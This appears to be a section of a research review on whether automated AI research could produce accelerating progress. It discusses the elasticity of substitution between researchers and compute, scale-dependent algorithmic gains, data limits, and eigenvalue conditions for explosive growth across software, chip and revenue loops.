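| Data or method | Raw compute | Frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Adjusted price of compute | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Based on local wage differences | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

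When raw compute is the input, the main estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments, is well above one, so labour substitutes easily for experiments. When frontier-sized experiments are the input, the estimate is about zero, which means that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. The exact figure is −0.10, and although the model does not allow a negative σ, this is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

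#### Why the results are opposite

Both results come from the same change in spending. As compute got cheaper, companies bought so much more of it that its share of their research spending rose. In the first version, this means they readily replaced labour with compute. In the second version, experiments got more expensive because the largest training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. Companies still spent a larger share on experiments, which suggests they could not easily do without them.

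For example, suppose that compute halves in price relative to wages, a company uses six times as much of it per researcher, and its largest training run grows eightfold. Measured in raw compute, use rises sixfold when the price halves, so σ is ln 6 / ln 2, or about 2.6. But a frontier-sized experiment now needs eight times the compute at half the price, so it costs four times as much. The number of these experiments per researcher falls to six-eighths of its earlier level, a drop of only a quarter when the price quadruples, so σ is about 0.2.

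#### Weaknesses in the data

Whitfill and Wu warn that neither estimate is reliable. They had fewer than 30 yearly observations from four companies. Their headcounts include staff who do no research, and they had to infer many wages from job advertisements and salary websites. If a company's researchers become better at using compute, it might also pay them more and buy more chips, which would look like substitution. The estimates based on local wage differences are meant to avoid this problem, and they are much the same.

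They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on OpenAI's reported spending of $1 billion on research and $3 billion on training. Epoch AI's breakdown suggests that most of the "training" money did not go to final runs either, and that other research used about nine times as much as the final runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect σ, because the method uses only percentage changes, but the ratio does seem to change, which would affect σ. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

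The assumption is especially damaging to the second version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes, so the data can't be used to learn what happens when it does. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. They also note that adding training compute to the equation changed σ, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. This seems to favour the second version, but the test is weak because their figures for research compute are their figures for training compute divided by three.

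The first version doesn't account for better algorithms, which make experiments cheaper, so the effective price of compute has fallen faster than the rental price of chips. Adjusting for this lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe this result as qualitatively similar to the others, but it is on the other side of the threshold, about one standard error below it. The evidence for easy substitution therefore depends on how they measure the price of compute.

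### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

Which of the two versions is right matters more than the exact value of either estimate. If tests on small models remain as informative as ever, a fixed stock of chips can run more useful tests as algorithms improve. If tests must grow in proportion to the largest models, better algorithms don't increase the number of useful tests, because they raise the effective compute of the experiment and of the largest training run by the same factor.

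The value of σ hardly matters in the favourable case, where each doubling of algorithmic efficiency halves the compute needed for a useful experiment and also doubles the number of automated researchers. Experiments and researchers both double, so research effort doubles too, however poorly one replaces the other. The condition for acceleration is again r > 1.

The resources needed for each experiment might also fall more slowly than that. Suppose each doubling of efficiency doubles automated labour but allows only 1.41 times as many useful experiments. If labour and experiments have equal fixed shares, research effort rises 1.68-fold and r must exceed 1.33. If both inputs are indispensable, effort eventually grows only as fast as the number of experiments, and r must exceed two.

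A company could try to bring about the favourable case by training models of the same quality with less and less compute, instead of making them more capable. Each full-sized experiment would then need less compute. This would produce a larger automated workforce of constant ability, and the company could later use its efficient methods to train a much better model. But it would have to automate all the necessary research tasks first.

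History offers some evidence on whether experiments must be large. Davidson argues that the number of near-frontier experiments the world has enough compute to run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it did not. However, the world total may be the wrong measure, because a leading company could have run as many large experiments as before if its research budget grew as fast as its training runs. The number of researchers also grew, which could have made up for some of the loss unless σ was close to zero.

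### Ways round the shortage

The most direct solution is to learn more from small experiments. This is sometimes possible, since OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from much smaller models. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a company that can learn as much from a run one thousandth of the frontier size as from a full-size run can do a thousand times as many useful experiments. If this advantage stays constant, it raises the pace only once and doesn't change the condition for explosive growth. Experiments would have to keep shrinking to keep up with a workforce that doubles repeatedly. After ten doublings, they would have to be about a thousand times smaller than at the start and just as informative.

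Automated researchers could also choose experiments better. Forethought suggests that they could look for bugs and design flaws before each run, then analyse its results together with those of every earlier experiment. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much progress would speed up if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median estimate was a sixfold speedup. This suggests that better judgement would greatly speed up progress even with limited compute, although the survey was small and the respondents were guessing about a hypothetical company.

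Some research needs few large experiments. Forethought's examples include fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), better prompts, and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools or work with other models. Researchers might also switch to a new approach to AI that needs less trial and error. Davidson points out that the production function treats research as limited by its scarcest input, whereas a company with several ways to improve AI needs only one that avoids the shortage. That method would still have to produce enough progress, and better prompts might not make up for a lack of progress in training methods.

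The main objection is that results from small models may not transfer to large ones. A method can fail in a small test but work at large scale, or look promising and then fail in a larger model. Better analysis of small runs can't fully solve this problem if the effect doesn't appear in them. Companies' budgets don't show how serious the problem is. OpenAI's 90% could have paid for thousands of small tests or about ten runs nearly as large as GPT-4.5's final one, and Cunningham and colleagues note that the breakdown of this spending is unclear.

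Davidson's tentative best guess is a 10–40% chance that, despite a shortage of compute, effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

### Evidence that would settle σ

Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on substitution between researchers and compute inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials. Assigning researchers and compute to teams at random would remove the main weakness of the price data, which is that wages, chip purchases and model sizes all change together.

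Small changes in labour would not be enough. With equal weights, the production function predicts these increases in research effort when compute is fixed:

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.33× | 1.41× | 1.47× |
| 10× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 4.6× |
| 100× | 2.0× | 10× | 35× |

Doubling a team's size would hardly distinguish between these cases, because differences in luck and talent would hide a gap of a few percent. A hundredfold increase would make the difference clear. A company couldn't arrange that with human researchers, but it could give one team a hundred times as much automated labour as another. The result would apply only to work that AI can already do, so the company would have to choose tasks on which agents are competent.

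The survey of research managers that Cunningham and colleagues propose would be cheaper, but its questions are about doubling researchers or compute, and the answers could be hard to interpret. Managers who expect 33% and 47% more research effort are giving almost the same answer, but in the table the first figure implies a ceiling of two and the second implies no ceiling. Questions about ten or a hundred times the labour would separate these cases better, although the answers would be even more speculative.

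A trial should also vary the size of the model each team tries to improve. If teams with the same compute made as much progress on large models as on small ones, raw compute would be the better measure. If progress fell roughly in proportion to the number of full-sized tests they could run, Whitfill and Wu's second version would be more accurate. The trial would need to check the improvements in large training runs, since a gain that disappears at full size would otherwise count as progress.

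## How better algorithms become better models

A company that finds and tests new methods still has to turn them into more capable models. ε(C,A) is the percentage gain in capabilities from a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency. Direct evidence of its size is scarce because companies usually change their algorithms, data and training compute together. Most models of acceleration therefore rely on an assumption about how algorithms and compute combine.

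### Treating algorithms as extra compute

Researchers usually assume that capabilities depend only on effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency (A) and training compute (T). Under this assumption, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as 1% more training compute, so researchers can estimate the effect of better algorithms from the observable effect of more compute.

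Cunningham and colleagues measure capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across many models, 1% more training compute goes with about 6.5% more capability. A doubling of compute therefore corresponds to about 4.5 index points (6.5 × ln 2), and a tenfold increase to about 15. By assumption, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same number of points as doubling compute. If the returns to research are one, progress then accelerates when each extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

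The index has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of compute over many orders of magnitude. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, the elasticity is also roughly constant, so accelerating efficiency would bring accelerating capabilities.

The assumption fails if new algorithms change the slope of that line. A method that halves the compute needed for any result moves the whole line sideways, adding 4.5 points for small and large laboratories alike. The line becomes steeper if a method saves proportionally more at larger scales, for example by halving the compute for a small training run but cutting it to a hundredth for a large one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, assumes in its main estimate of algorithmic progress that all improvements shift the line sideways. It leaves the other possibility to future work, because a test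 would need evidence from training budgets of very different sizes.

### Gains that grow with the training run

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to see which kind of improvement had mattered more. They started from an earlier estimate that language model pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to trace this gain to particular inventions.

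They first removed improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. They tested:

- activation functions, the formulas that determine each artificial neuron's output
- positional encodings, which give the model the order of the words
- normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range
- optimisers and learning-rate schedules, which control how training adjusts the model

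Most of these changes brought less than a twofold gain. Another test compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time. Together, the changes made training 7.9 times more efficient, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways to split text into pieces, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network at a time, raises the total to about 76, which still leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

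Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers). To reach a modest level of accuracy, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a higher level, it needed 29 times as much, and the fitted curves imply about 77 times at the scale of training runs in 2017. By contrast, a Transformer without the improvements made after 2017 scaled almost as well as a modern one, so those improvements give roughly the same gain at every size.

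They identified one other change whose value depends on scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022, the "Chinchilla" study found that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. The two rules give similar results in small training runs but different results in large ones.

The table shows the estimated gains at a typical 2023 scale of about 10^22 operations. The last column gives each change's share of the total doublings.

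| Change | Gain in efficiency | Depends on scale? | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | Yes | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7× | Yes | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6× | No | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | – | 100% |

At 10^16 operations, the total gain over the same period may have been only 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year, compared with 2.1-fold a year at the larger scale.

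Most of the measured progress therefore required larger training runs as well as new ideas. If each year's models are compared with an LSTM, efficiency keeps rising as the runs get larger, even if nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained on growing amounts of compute. The models' efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

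The frontier figures are much less certain than the small-scale ones, because they extrapolate the LSTM results by about five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two curves' slopes were 25% smaller or larger, the total of 3,360 could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have scaled better. Cunningham and colleagues say the study shows conclusively that the A × T formula is wrong, while Epoch AI finds it persuasive but not decisive. The experiments establish that the Transformer's advantage grows, since it more than tripled within the range they covered, but not how large it is in the largest runs.

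The study also covers only pretraining, and only up to 2023. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts designs grew with compute, reaching sevenfold in one and twentyfold in the other. It also suggests that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably works better at scale, because a model has to solve some of the problems before training can reward its successes. Nobody has measured this as carefully as the switch to Transformers.

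### Progress when compute stops growing

If larger training runs produced part of the past gains, the usual estimates overstate how much research contributed. Forethought calculates in its notes, using figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach study, that efficiency doubled every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months with compute fixed at 10^18 operations. Even that slower rate comes almost entirely from the invention of the Transformer. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that if progress is half as fast at fixed compute, r is also half as large, so an r of 1.2 would become 0.6 and the acceleration would fade.

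Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme model to show how progress could stall altogether:

C = min(A, T) × T

Capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. While A is smaller, this is the usual formula, A × T. Once A is larger, capability is T², and better algorithms no longer increase it.

Suppose training compute stays at 100 units. As A rises from 25 to 50 and then 100, capability rises from 2,500 to 5,000 and then 10,000, but it is still 10,000 when A reaches 200. The elasticity of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency has fallen from one to zero, so the core feedback loop stops working. Cheaper inference could still let the company run more copies of the same model, but the models would no longer get better. If the company then doubled its training compute to 200, capability would rise to 40,000, because the unused algorithmic improvements would also take effect.

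Measured efficiency can also be misleading in this model. A researcher who assumes the usual formula calculates efficiency as C/T. Once A is larger than T, C/T equals T, so measured efficiency doubles whenever compute doubles, even with no new discoveries.

Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the historical pattern. Companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have more compute every year, which gave them little reason to look for the best methods at a fixed size. If compute stopped growing, human or automated researchers could look for ways to get more from small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this response directed technical change. If the response is strong, past progress at fixed compute underestimates the progress researchers could make once compute stopped growing.

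There is little evidence for or against large gains at fixed compute. Epoch AI suspects they are hard to find, since otherwise researchers would probably have found them already. Companies had some incentive to look, because a method that halves the cost of a training run saves money whether or not the next run is larger. But companies could reliably improve models by buying more chips, so they may not have looked very hard.

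Fixed compute could also make scale-dependent methods harder to discover because, as Gundlach and colleagues note, these methods may look unimpressive or even harmful at the scales a company can test. The level at which compute stops growing also matters. If each increase in scale opens up new improvements, as Forethought suggests, a company that stopped at 10^32 operations could have far more left to discover than one that stopped at 10^27, and its rate of progress might be very different from past rates.

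### How much of the progress is data

Most estimates of algorithmic progress include the gains from better training data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that these gains account for a large fraction of the total. The Chinese model Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training method as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes this to a larger training set with a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions, similar to benchmark tasks. Millidge presents the argument as an opinion based on experience and proposes testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with equal compute.

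Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a small version of that test. They took one public model design and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 operations. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold, so data accounted for about two-thirds of the doublings in efficiency. The two gains were mostly independent.

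This supports Millidge's claim for small models, but the balance could differ at the frontier. Patel and Han note that much work on model design has made large training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable, and small runs benefit little from that. Small models may also gain more from clean data because they have little capacity for anything else.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found evidence for this second point. They filtered a sample of web text to varying degrees, keeping as little as 2% of it. Models trained with little compute did better on filtered text, but with enough compute, the larger models did best on the whole sample. Some even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order. For a full crawl of the web, they predict that training without filtering could become the best choice at about 10^30 operations.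 Filtering's advantage therefore shrinks as training runs grow, unlike the Transformer's, which increases. A company with fixed compute would keep the advantage from filtering, but it couldn't keep improving the same text by filtering it.

### Running short of data

The supply of web text grows by only about 3% a year, while the compute companies use for pretraining grows fourfold. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how to train on a fixed amount of text when compute is plentiful. With ordinary methods, a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text. The researchers used a penalty against memorisation 30 times stronger than usual, trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that their best combination needs about a fifth as much text as ordinary training.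 In a test on mathematical text, their method did better with 4 billion tokens (pieces of words) than the standard method did with 73 billion.

Other methods extend a limited supply of text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that models can train on the same text about four times with almost no loss compared with new text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) finds that training on rephrased documents adds to the gain from averaging several models. A model can also write its own training documents from a fixed collection of text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) explains that this adds no new information but makes connections between the original documents explicit, so the model learns more from them.

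Most of these methods save data by using more compute, so they do little to help a company whose compute is fixed. Some synthetic data does save training compute. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) cites a study in which a mixture with about 30% rephrased text made training 5 to 10 times faster, although producing the text also takes compute.

A company with fixed compute may not need more data. Forethought argues that a software intelligence explosion consists of getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data, so the amount of text doesn't have to grow. It expects data quality to be a bigger problem. Companies now improve their data by removing poor text and paying experts for demonstrations, which brings it closer to the level of the best humans. Humans can't demonstrate anything beyond that level, so AI systems would have to produce better examples by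 thinking for longer, or set themselves harder tasks than people have built.

AI models would also lack training material about their own inventions. Current models work well with Transformers partly because people have written millions of explanations of them and programs that use them. A new technique would start with a single description, so models that need many examples would at first use it poorly.

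Forethought expects these problems to slow a software explosion, probably by less than a factor of two, but not to stop it from accelerating. For example, if every step takes 50% longer, doublings that would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so each is still shorter than the last. This assumes the slowdown factor stays constant. Estimates of r come from years when companies could draw on human knowledge to improve their data. If superhuman data gets harder to improve at every step, the slowdown factor grows, r is lower than estimated, and progress might not accelerate at all.

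### When progress in one component runs out

AI systems probably won't improve every part of training equally. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as making programs run faster, and smaller gains in network design. This could produce a burst of progress that looks like self-sustaining acceleration until improving the easily checked parts no longer matters.

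In one of their examples, training needs two processes whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI improves only the second process. Suppose that process requires 90 units of resources at first and the first process requires 10. AI halves the 90 units in 12 months, and each further halving takes three-quarters as long as the one before.

| Halving | Time taken | Cost of improved process | Total cost | Growth of overall efficiency, per year |
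|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 45 | 55 | 82% |
| 2nd | 9 months | 22.5 | 32.5 | 102% |
| 3rd | 6.8 months | 11.3 | 21.3 | 113% |
| 4th | 5.1 months | 5.6 | 15.6 | 107% |
| 5th | 3.8 months | 2.8 | 12.8 | 87% |
| 6th | 2.8 months | 1.4 | 11.4 | 63% |

Overall growth rises for more than two years and then falls, even though the halvings keep getting faster, because the other process still takes 10 units. The example is generous, because in a real loop slower overall progress would slow the gains in capability and eventually the halvings too. Someone who saw only the total during the first two years couldn't distinguish this spurt from a lasting acceleration. Recording each component separately would give an earlier warning.

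A component can also reach its own limit, and most of the gain comes early. Raising a program from 50% to 75% of its maximum efficiency speeds it up by a factor of 1.5, but raising it from 75% to 95% speeds it up by a factor of only about 1.27.

The historical record suggests that small, easily checked changes could run out quickly. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that one change of architecture produced 72% of the doublings, while most of the smaller improvements brought less than a 1.5-fold gain each. AI systems that are good only at small improvements would therefore speed up the less important part of research. Progress could still continue in spurts if these systems learned to improve another component before gains from the first ran out.

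### Narrow and broad capabilities

A single index of capabilities can hide a similar imbalance between skills. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that are useful in the rest of the economy. The core feedback loop depends only on the narrow capabilities, so algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while models improved slowly on most paid work.

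Better algorithms might be enough to make models superhuman at optimising programs but leave them short of the data they need for other work, because some skills are much easier to check than others. A computer can test whether a program works and how fast it runs without human help, so models can practise such tasks many times and learn from every success. Judging a business plan or a long negotiation takes people and time, and companies have little data on how experts do such work.

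For broad capabilities to accelerate, efficiency must grow faster and each gain in efficiency must keep improving broad skills. Suppose efficiency doubles once in the first year and twice in the second. If a doubling adds four points to an index of broad skills in the first year but only 1.5 in the second, broad progress slows from four points a year to three. Cunningham and colleagues call the change in how strongly efficiency affects broad skills a superelasticity, because it is the elasticity of an elasticity. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. AI could then solve old mathematical problems while progress in messier fields remains slow.

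The division between the two kinds of skill is a simplification, and gains could spread from one to the other. Forethought thinks they would most likely spread through a learning algorithm that needs far fewer examples. Learning methods transfer to new tasks much better than trained networks, which often transfer poorly. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, but the method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered both games. Similarly, the Transformer, which researchers developed for text, also works for images and sound. Researchers could develop a new method on coding and mathematics, test it on unrelated digital tasks such as games or accounting software, and then try it on a few real jobs.

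Such a method would greatly reduce the data that broad skills require. In Forethought's example, 1,000 people in one occupation record their work for four months, which would supply more than 300 years of experience. That might be plenty for a system that learns as efficiently as a person, though far too little for current training methods. But companies might refuse to share such records with an AI developer.

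Forethought is unsure whether models trained from scratch will ever learn as efficiently as people, and it is unclear how much they have improved so far. Forethought also sees other routes, such as models learning better from information they receive while working. The progress on repeated text is encouraging but much smaller than the remaining gap, and achieving it took extra compute.

Cunningham and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that automated researchers that do well on benchmarks may be poor at the major breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new settings. The narrow loop might then never produce the discovery needed to extend its gains to those settings. But the group also thinks a narrow system could find an algorithm for efficient learning while trying to improve its benchmark scores. Efficient learning is at least easy to measure on digital tasks, because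 researchers can count how many examples a model needs to reach a given score.

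## Loops through revenue, chips and the wider economy

The supply of chips is growing fast, partly because AI has become more useful, although most of the arguments so far hold it fixed. More chips would help a software loop by allowing more experiments and the larger training runs that some algorithms need before they improve results. But the loops that produce chips run through customers, investors, factories and power stations, so each cycle takes much longer than in a software loop.

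### From better models to more compute

An AI company can spend the revenue from a better model on more compute. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies such as Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave. Revenue therefore passes from the AI company to a cloud company, which orders chips from a designer such as Nvidia. The designer then pays a manufacturer to make them. In the short run, an AI company can also get more compute by outbidding a cloud company's other customers, but this doesn't increase the world's total.

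Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, with Anthropic a notable outlier. Outside investors still finance most of these companies' spending, so chip purchases depend mainly on what investors expect future models to earn. Investors can speed up the loop by providing money before the sales arrive, but if they lose confidence, the loop can stop even while models are still improving.

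Strategists at Goldman Sachs expect the five largest American cloud companies to spend $1.2 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2027, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *AI giants' spending poised to exceed $1.2 trillion in 2027* (2026). The strategists calculate that the companies will need about $300 billion a year in AI revenue to break even.

The loop through the wider economy is much weaker so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years, and on average the executives expected it to raise output by 0.8% over the next three. Growth that small would pay for very few extra chips, so for now the loop runs through the budgets of AI and cloud companies.

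### Better chips and more chips

AI can also increase the supply of compute directly, by designing better chips. Each dollar then buys more computation, and the new chips can run more automated chip designers. The returns to hardware research have been much higher than those to software research. But in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson estimated that cumulative spending on hardware research was growing by only about 5% a year, which meant it doubled about every 14 years.

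Automated designers could greatly increase research effort, but their designs would still have to be manufactured, sometimes in a new or upgraded factory. The new chips can contribute to further AI research only once they are running in data centres.

The other way to get more compute is to make more chips with existing technology. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, consider an economy with fully automated production, where machines can make more machines. Suppose a set of machines can build a copy of itself in two years. One set would become 32 in ten years without any new ideas or human workers. This is exponential growth at a steady rate, but the rate would rise if research kept shortening the doubling time.

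### When compute stops being an outside input

Compute is exogenous to the loop if companies would buy the same number of chips even if models stopped improving. If they would buy fewer, the difference is due to feedback. Companies would still need chips to serve existing models, but investors would be unlikely to finance a rapid expansion without expecting better models.

Including compute in the loop makes "self-sustaining" a weaker claim. A software intelligence explosion has to accelerate without any new chips. If the loop includes buying more chips, progress only has to accelerate without growth in the inputs outside the loop, such as the human workforce, land and natural resources. This is easier to achieve, but it can take far longer.

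A loop that looks self-sustaining in one company's accounts may be impossible for all companies together. A single company can often double its chip order without much effect on the price. If every company does the same, they bid up the price of chips, electricity and construction workers. Part of one company's growth may also come from taking supplies from other buyers, or from investors moving money out of other industries.

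### Research sectors that feed one another

Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek developed a general condition for explosive (faster than exponential) growth in an economy with several kinds of research. Their paper models an innovation network, in which progress and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. The network contains technological loops between research sectors and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

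To apply the condition, researchers arrange the elasticities in a matrix with a row and a column for each sector. Each entry is the percentage change in one sector's pace of improvement when its own or another sector's technology is 1% better. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above one.

Here is a simple case with invented numbers:

| | Software 1% better | Chips 1% better |
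|---|---|---|
| Pace of software improvement | +0.8% | +0.3% |
| Pace of chip improvement | +0.3% | +0.8% |

If chips never change, a 1% improvement in software raises the pace of further improvement by only 0.8%, so the percentage growth rate falls. The same is true of chips if software never changes. But if both improve by 1%, the pace in each rises by 1.1%, with 0.8% coming from its own improvement and 0.3% from the other's. That is more than 1%, so both growth rates rise. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the fifth takes about 21 months when software improves alone, but only about 9 months when software and chips improve together.

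The largest eigenvalue here is 1.1. Because the two sectors are mirror images, adding up either row is enough to find it. That shortcut fails when the sectors differ:

| | Software 1% better | Chips 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of software improvement | +0.9% | +0.4% |
| Pace of chip improvement | +0.3% | +0.5% |

If both technologies are 1% better, the pace of improvement rises by 1.3% in software but only 0.8% in chips, so the rows give opposite answers about whether growth accelerates. This can be resolved by finding a mix of improvements that raises the two paces in the same proportions as the mix itself. Here that mix is 2% in software and 1% in chips. It raises the pace of software improvement by 2 × 0.9% + 0.4% = 2.2%, and that of chips by 2 × 0.3% + 0.5% = 1.1%. Both figures are 1.1 times the original improvements. This common factor is the eigenvalue, and because it exceeds one,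 growth accelerates even though chips respond weakly.

If two sectors would each fade alone, an equivalent test is that growth accelerates when the product of the two cross-effects (0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12) is larger than the product of the amounts by which the sectors fall short of one on their own (0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05). If both cross-effects were 0.2, their product would be 0.04, the eigenvalue would be about 0.98, and growth would slowly fade.

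Fully automated production is a special case because 1% more machines produce 1% more new machines. The sector's effect on itself is therefore exactly one, leaving no shortfall, and even a weak two-way connection with research makes growth accelerate. Scarce land or minerals would lower the effect below one, and the connection would again have to be strong enough to make up the difference.

#### Adding revenue to the software loop

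Cunningham and colleagues apply the test to an economy or a single AI company that buys compute and data in proportion to its output. They show that the eigenvalue condition then becomes a sum of three terms:

- the core software loop
- the loop in which revenue pays for training compute and data
- the loop in which revenue pays for experiment and inference compute used in research

Progress accelerates if the sum exceeds one. Suppose the core loop has a strength of 0.5, so software progress would fade on a fixed stock of chips. On the scale that Cunningham and colleagues use, 1% more training compute means about 6.5% more capability. If each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index brings about 5% more revenue, the training term is 6.5 × 0.05 = 0.325, leaving out data. If the returns to research are one and compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, the research term is two-thirds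 of the training term, or 0.217. Together with the core loop, these terms add up to 1.04, just enough for progress to accelerate.

The 5% is hypothetical, and the true figure is hard to measure. If revenue triples in a year when the index rises by 12 points, each point corresponds to about 9% more revenue. But some of the added revenue comes from new customers who would have bought the previous model too, so better capabilities don't account for all of the growth.

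The condition also leaves out timing. Two economies with the same eigenvalue could take a month or a decade over the next doubling.

### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When AI did all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, simulated growth became infinite (a singularity) within six years. The result shows how a small amount of automation outside software can matter when the loops reinforce one another. The simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, so it is not a forecast of a singularity by 2032.

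The economic loop accounts for part of the acceleration. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, growth is explosive if each dollar the economy spends on running AI models ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. The return need not be immediate. A dollar spent on chip research may bring in nothing for years, then lower the cost of every later AI system.

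The effect of automating 5% of tasks depends on how well plentiful AI labour can make up for scarce human labour. Suppose each task has a fixed share of research effort (an elasticity of substitution, σ, of one) and AI does 5% of the tasks in chip research. A thousand times more AI labour then raises total effort by a factor of 1,000^0.05, or about 1.4. That is a small gain for so much labour, but adding more AI labour would keep raising effort without limit. With the lower σ of 0.61 that Tadepalli used for AI research, automating the same 5% of tasks could never raise effort by more than about 14%.

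Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if tasks are automated fast enough. That condition is hard to meet because much of the work outside software is physical, such as installing equipment in a chip factory or connecting a data centre to the grid, and better software alone will not automate it. If automation stayed at 5% in these sectors and tasks were poor substitutes for one another, these sectors would soon limit growth again.

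The standard growth models also assume that any number of researchers can usefully work at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, but its author still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion.

### Two earlier models

Earlier models of AI and the economy also contained these loops, but they treated investment differently.

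| Model | Where growth in compute comes from | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Mostly assumed growth in spending, plus better chips and economic growth | Median of about 3 years from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them |
| GATE, 2025 | Investment chosen to maximise the long-run value of consumption | World growth at 2 to 20 times its usual rate of about 3% a year |
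| Davidson and colleagues, 2026 | Output that finances research in connected sectors | Singularity within six years, given full automation of software research and 5% elsewhere |

Davidson's 2023 model multiplies software efficiency, computation per dollar and dollars spent to get the effective compute of the largest training run. He guessed that full automation would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. With his best-guess inputs, the transition from 20% to full automation takes about 12 years if only human investment grows, and about 5 if AI also speeds up research and the economy. Varying the inputs at random gives a median of 3 years, with a tenth of the results below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5.

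Most of the spending in that model comes from outside the loop. Davidson assumed that world spending on AI computation would double about every three years once people recognised AI's potential. He based this on the growth of the chip industry, the time needed to build factories and the expansion of arms production in wartime. In the model, AI adds to this spending only by making the economy grow faster. Actual spending has risen much faster than Davidson assumed. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that capital spending by nine large cloud companies will rise 106% in 2026, to $957 billion.

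The 2023 model includes physical bottlenecks. Davidson guessed that unlimited AI workers without additional equipment would raise GDP about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. But the model ignores many delays in training and deploying AI, so it predicts too fast a transition.

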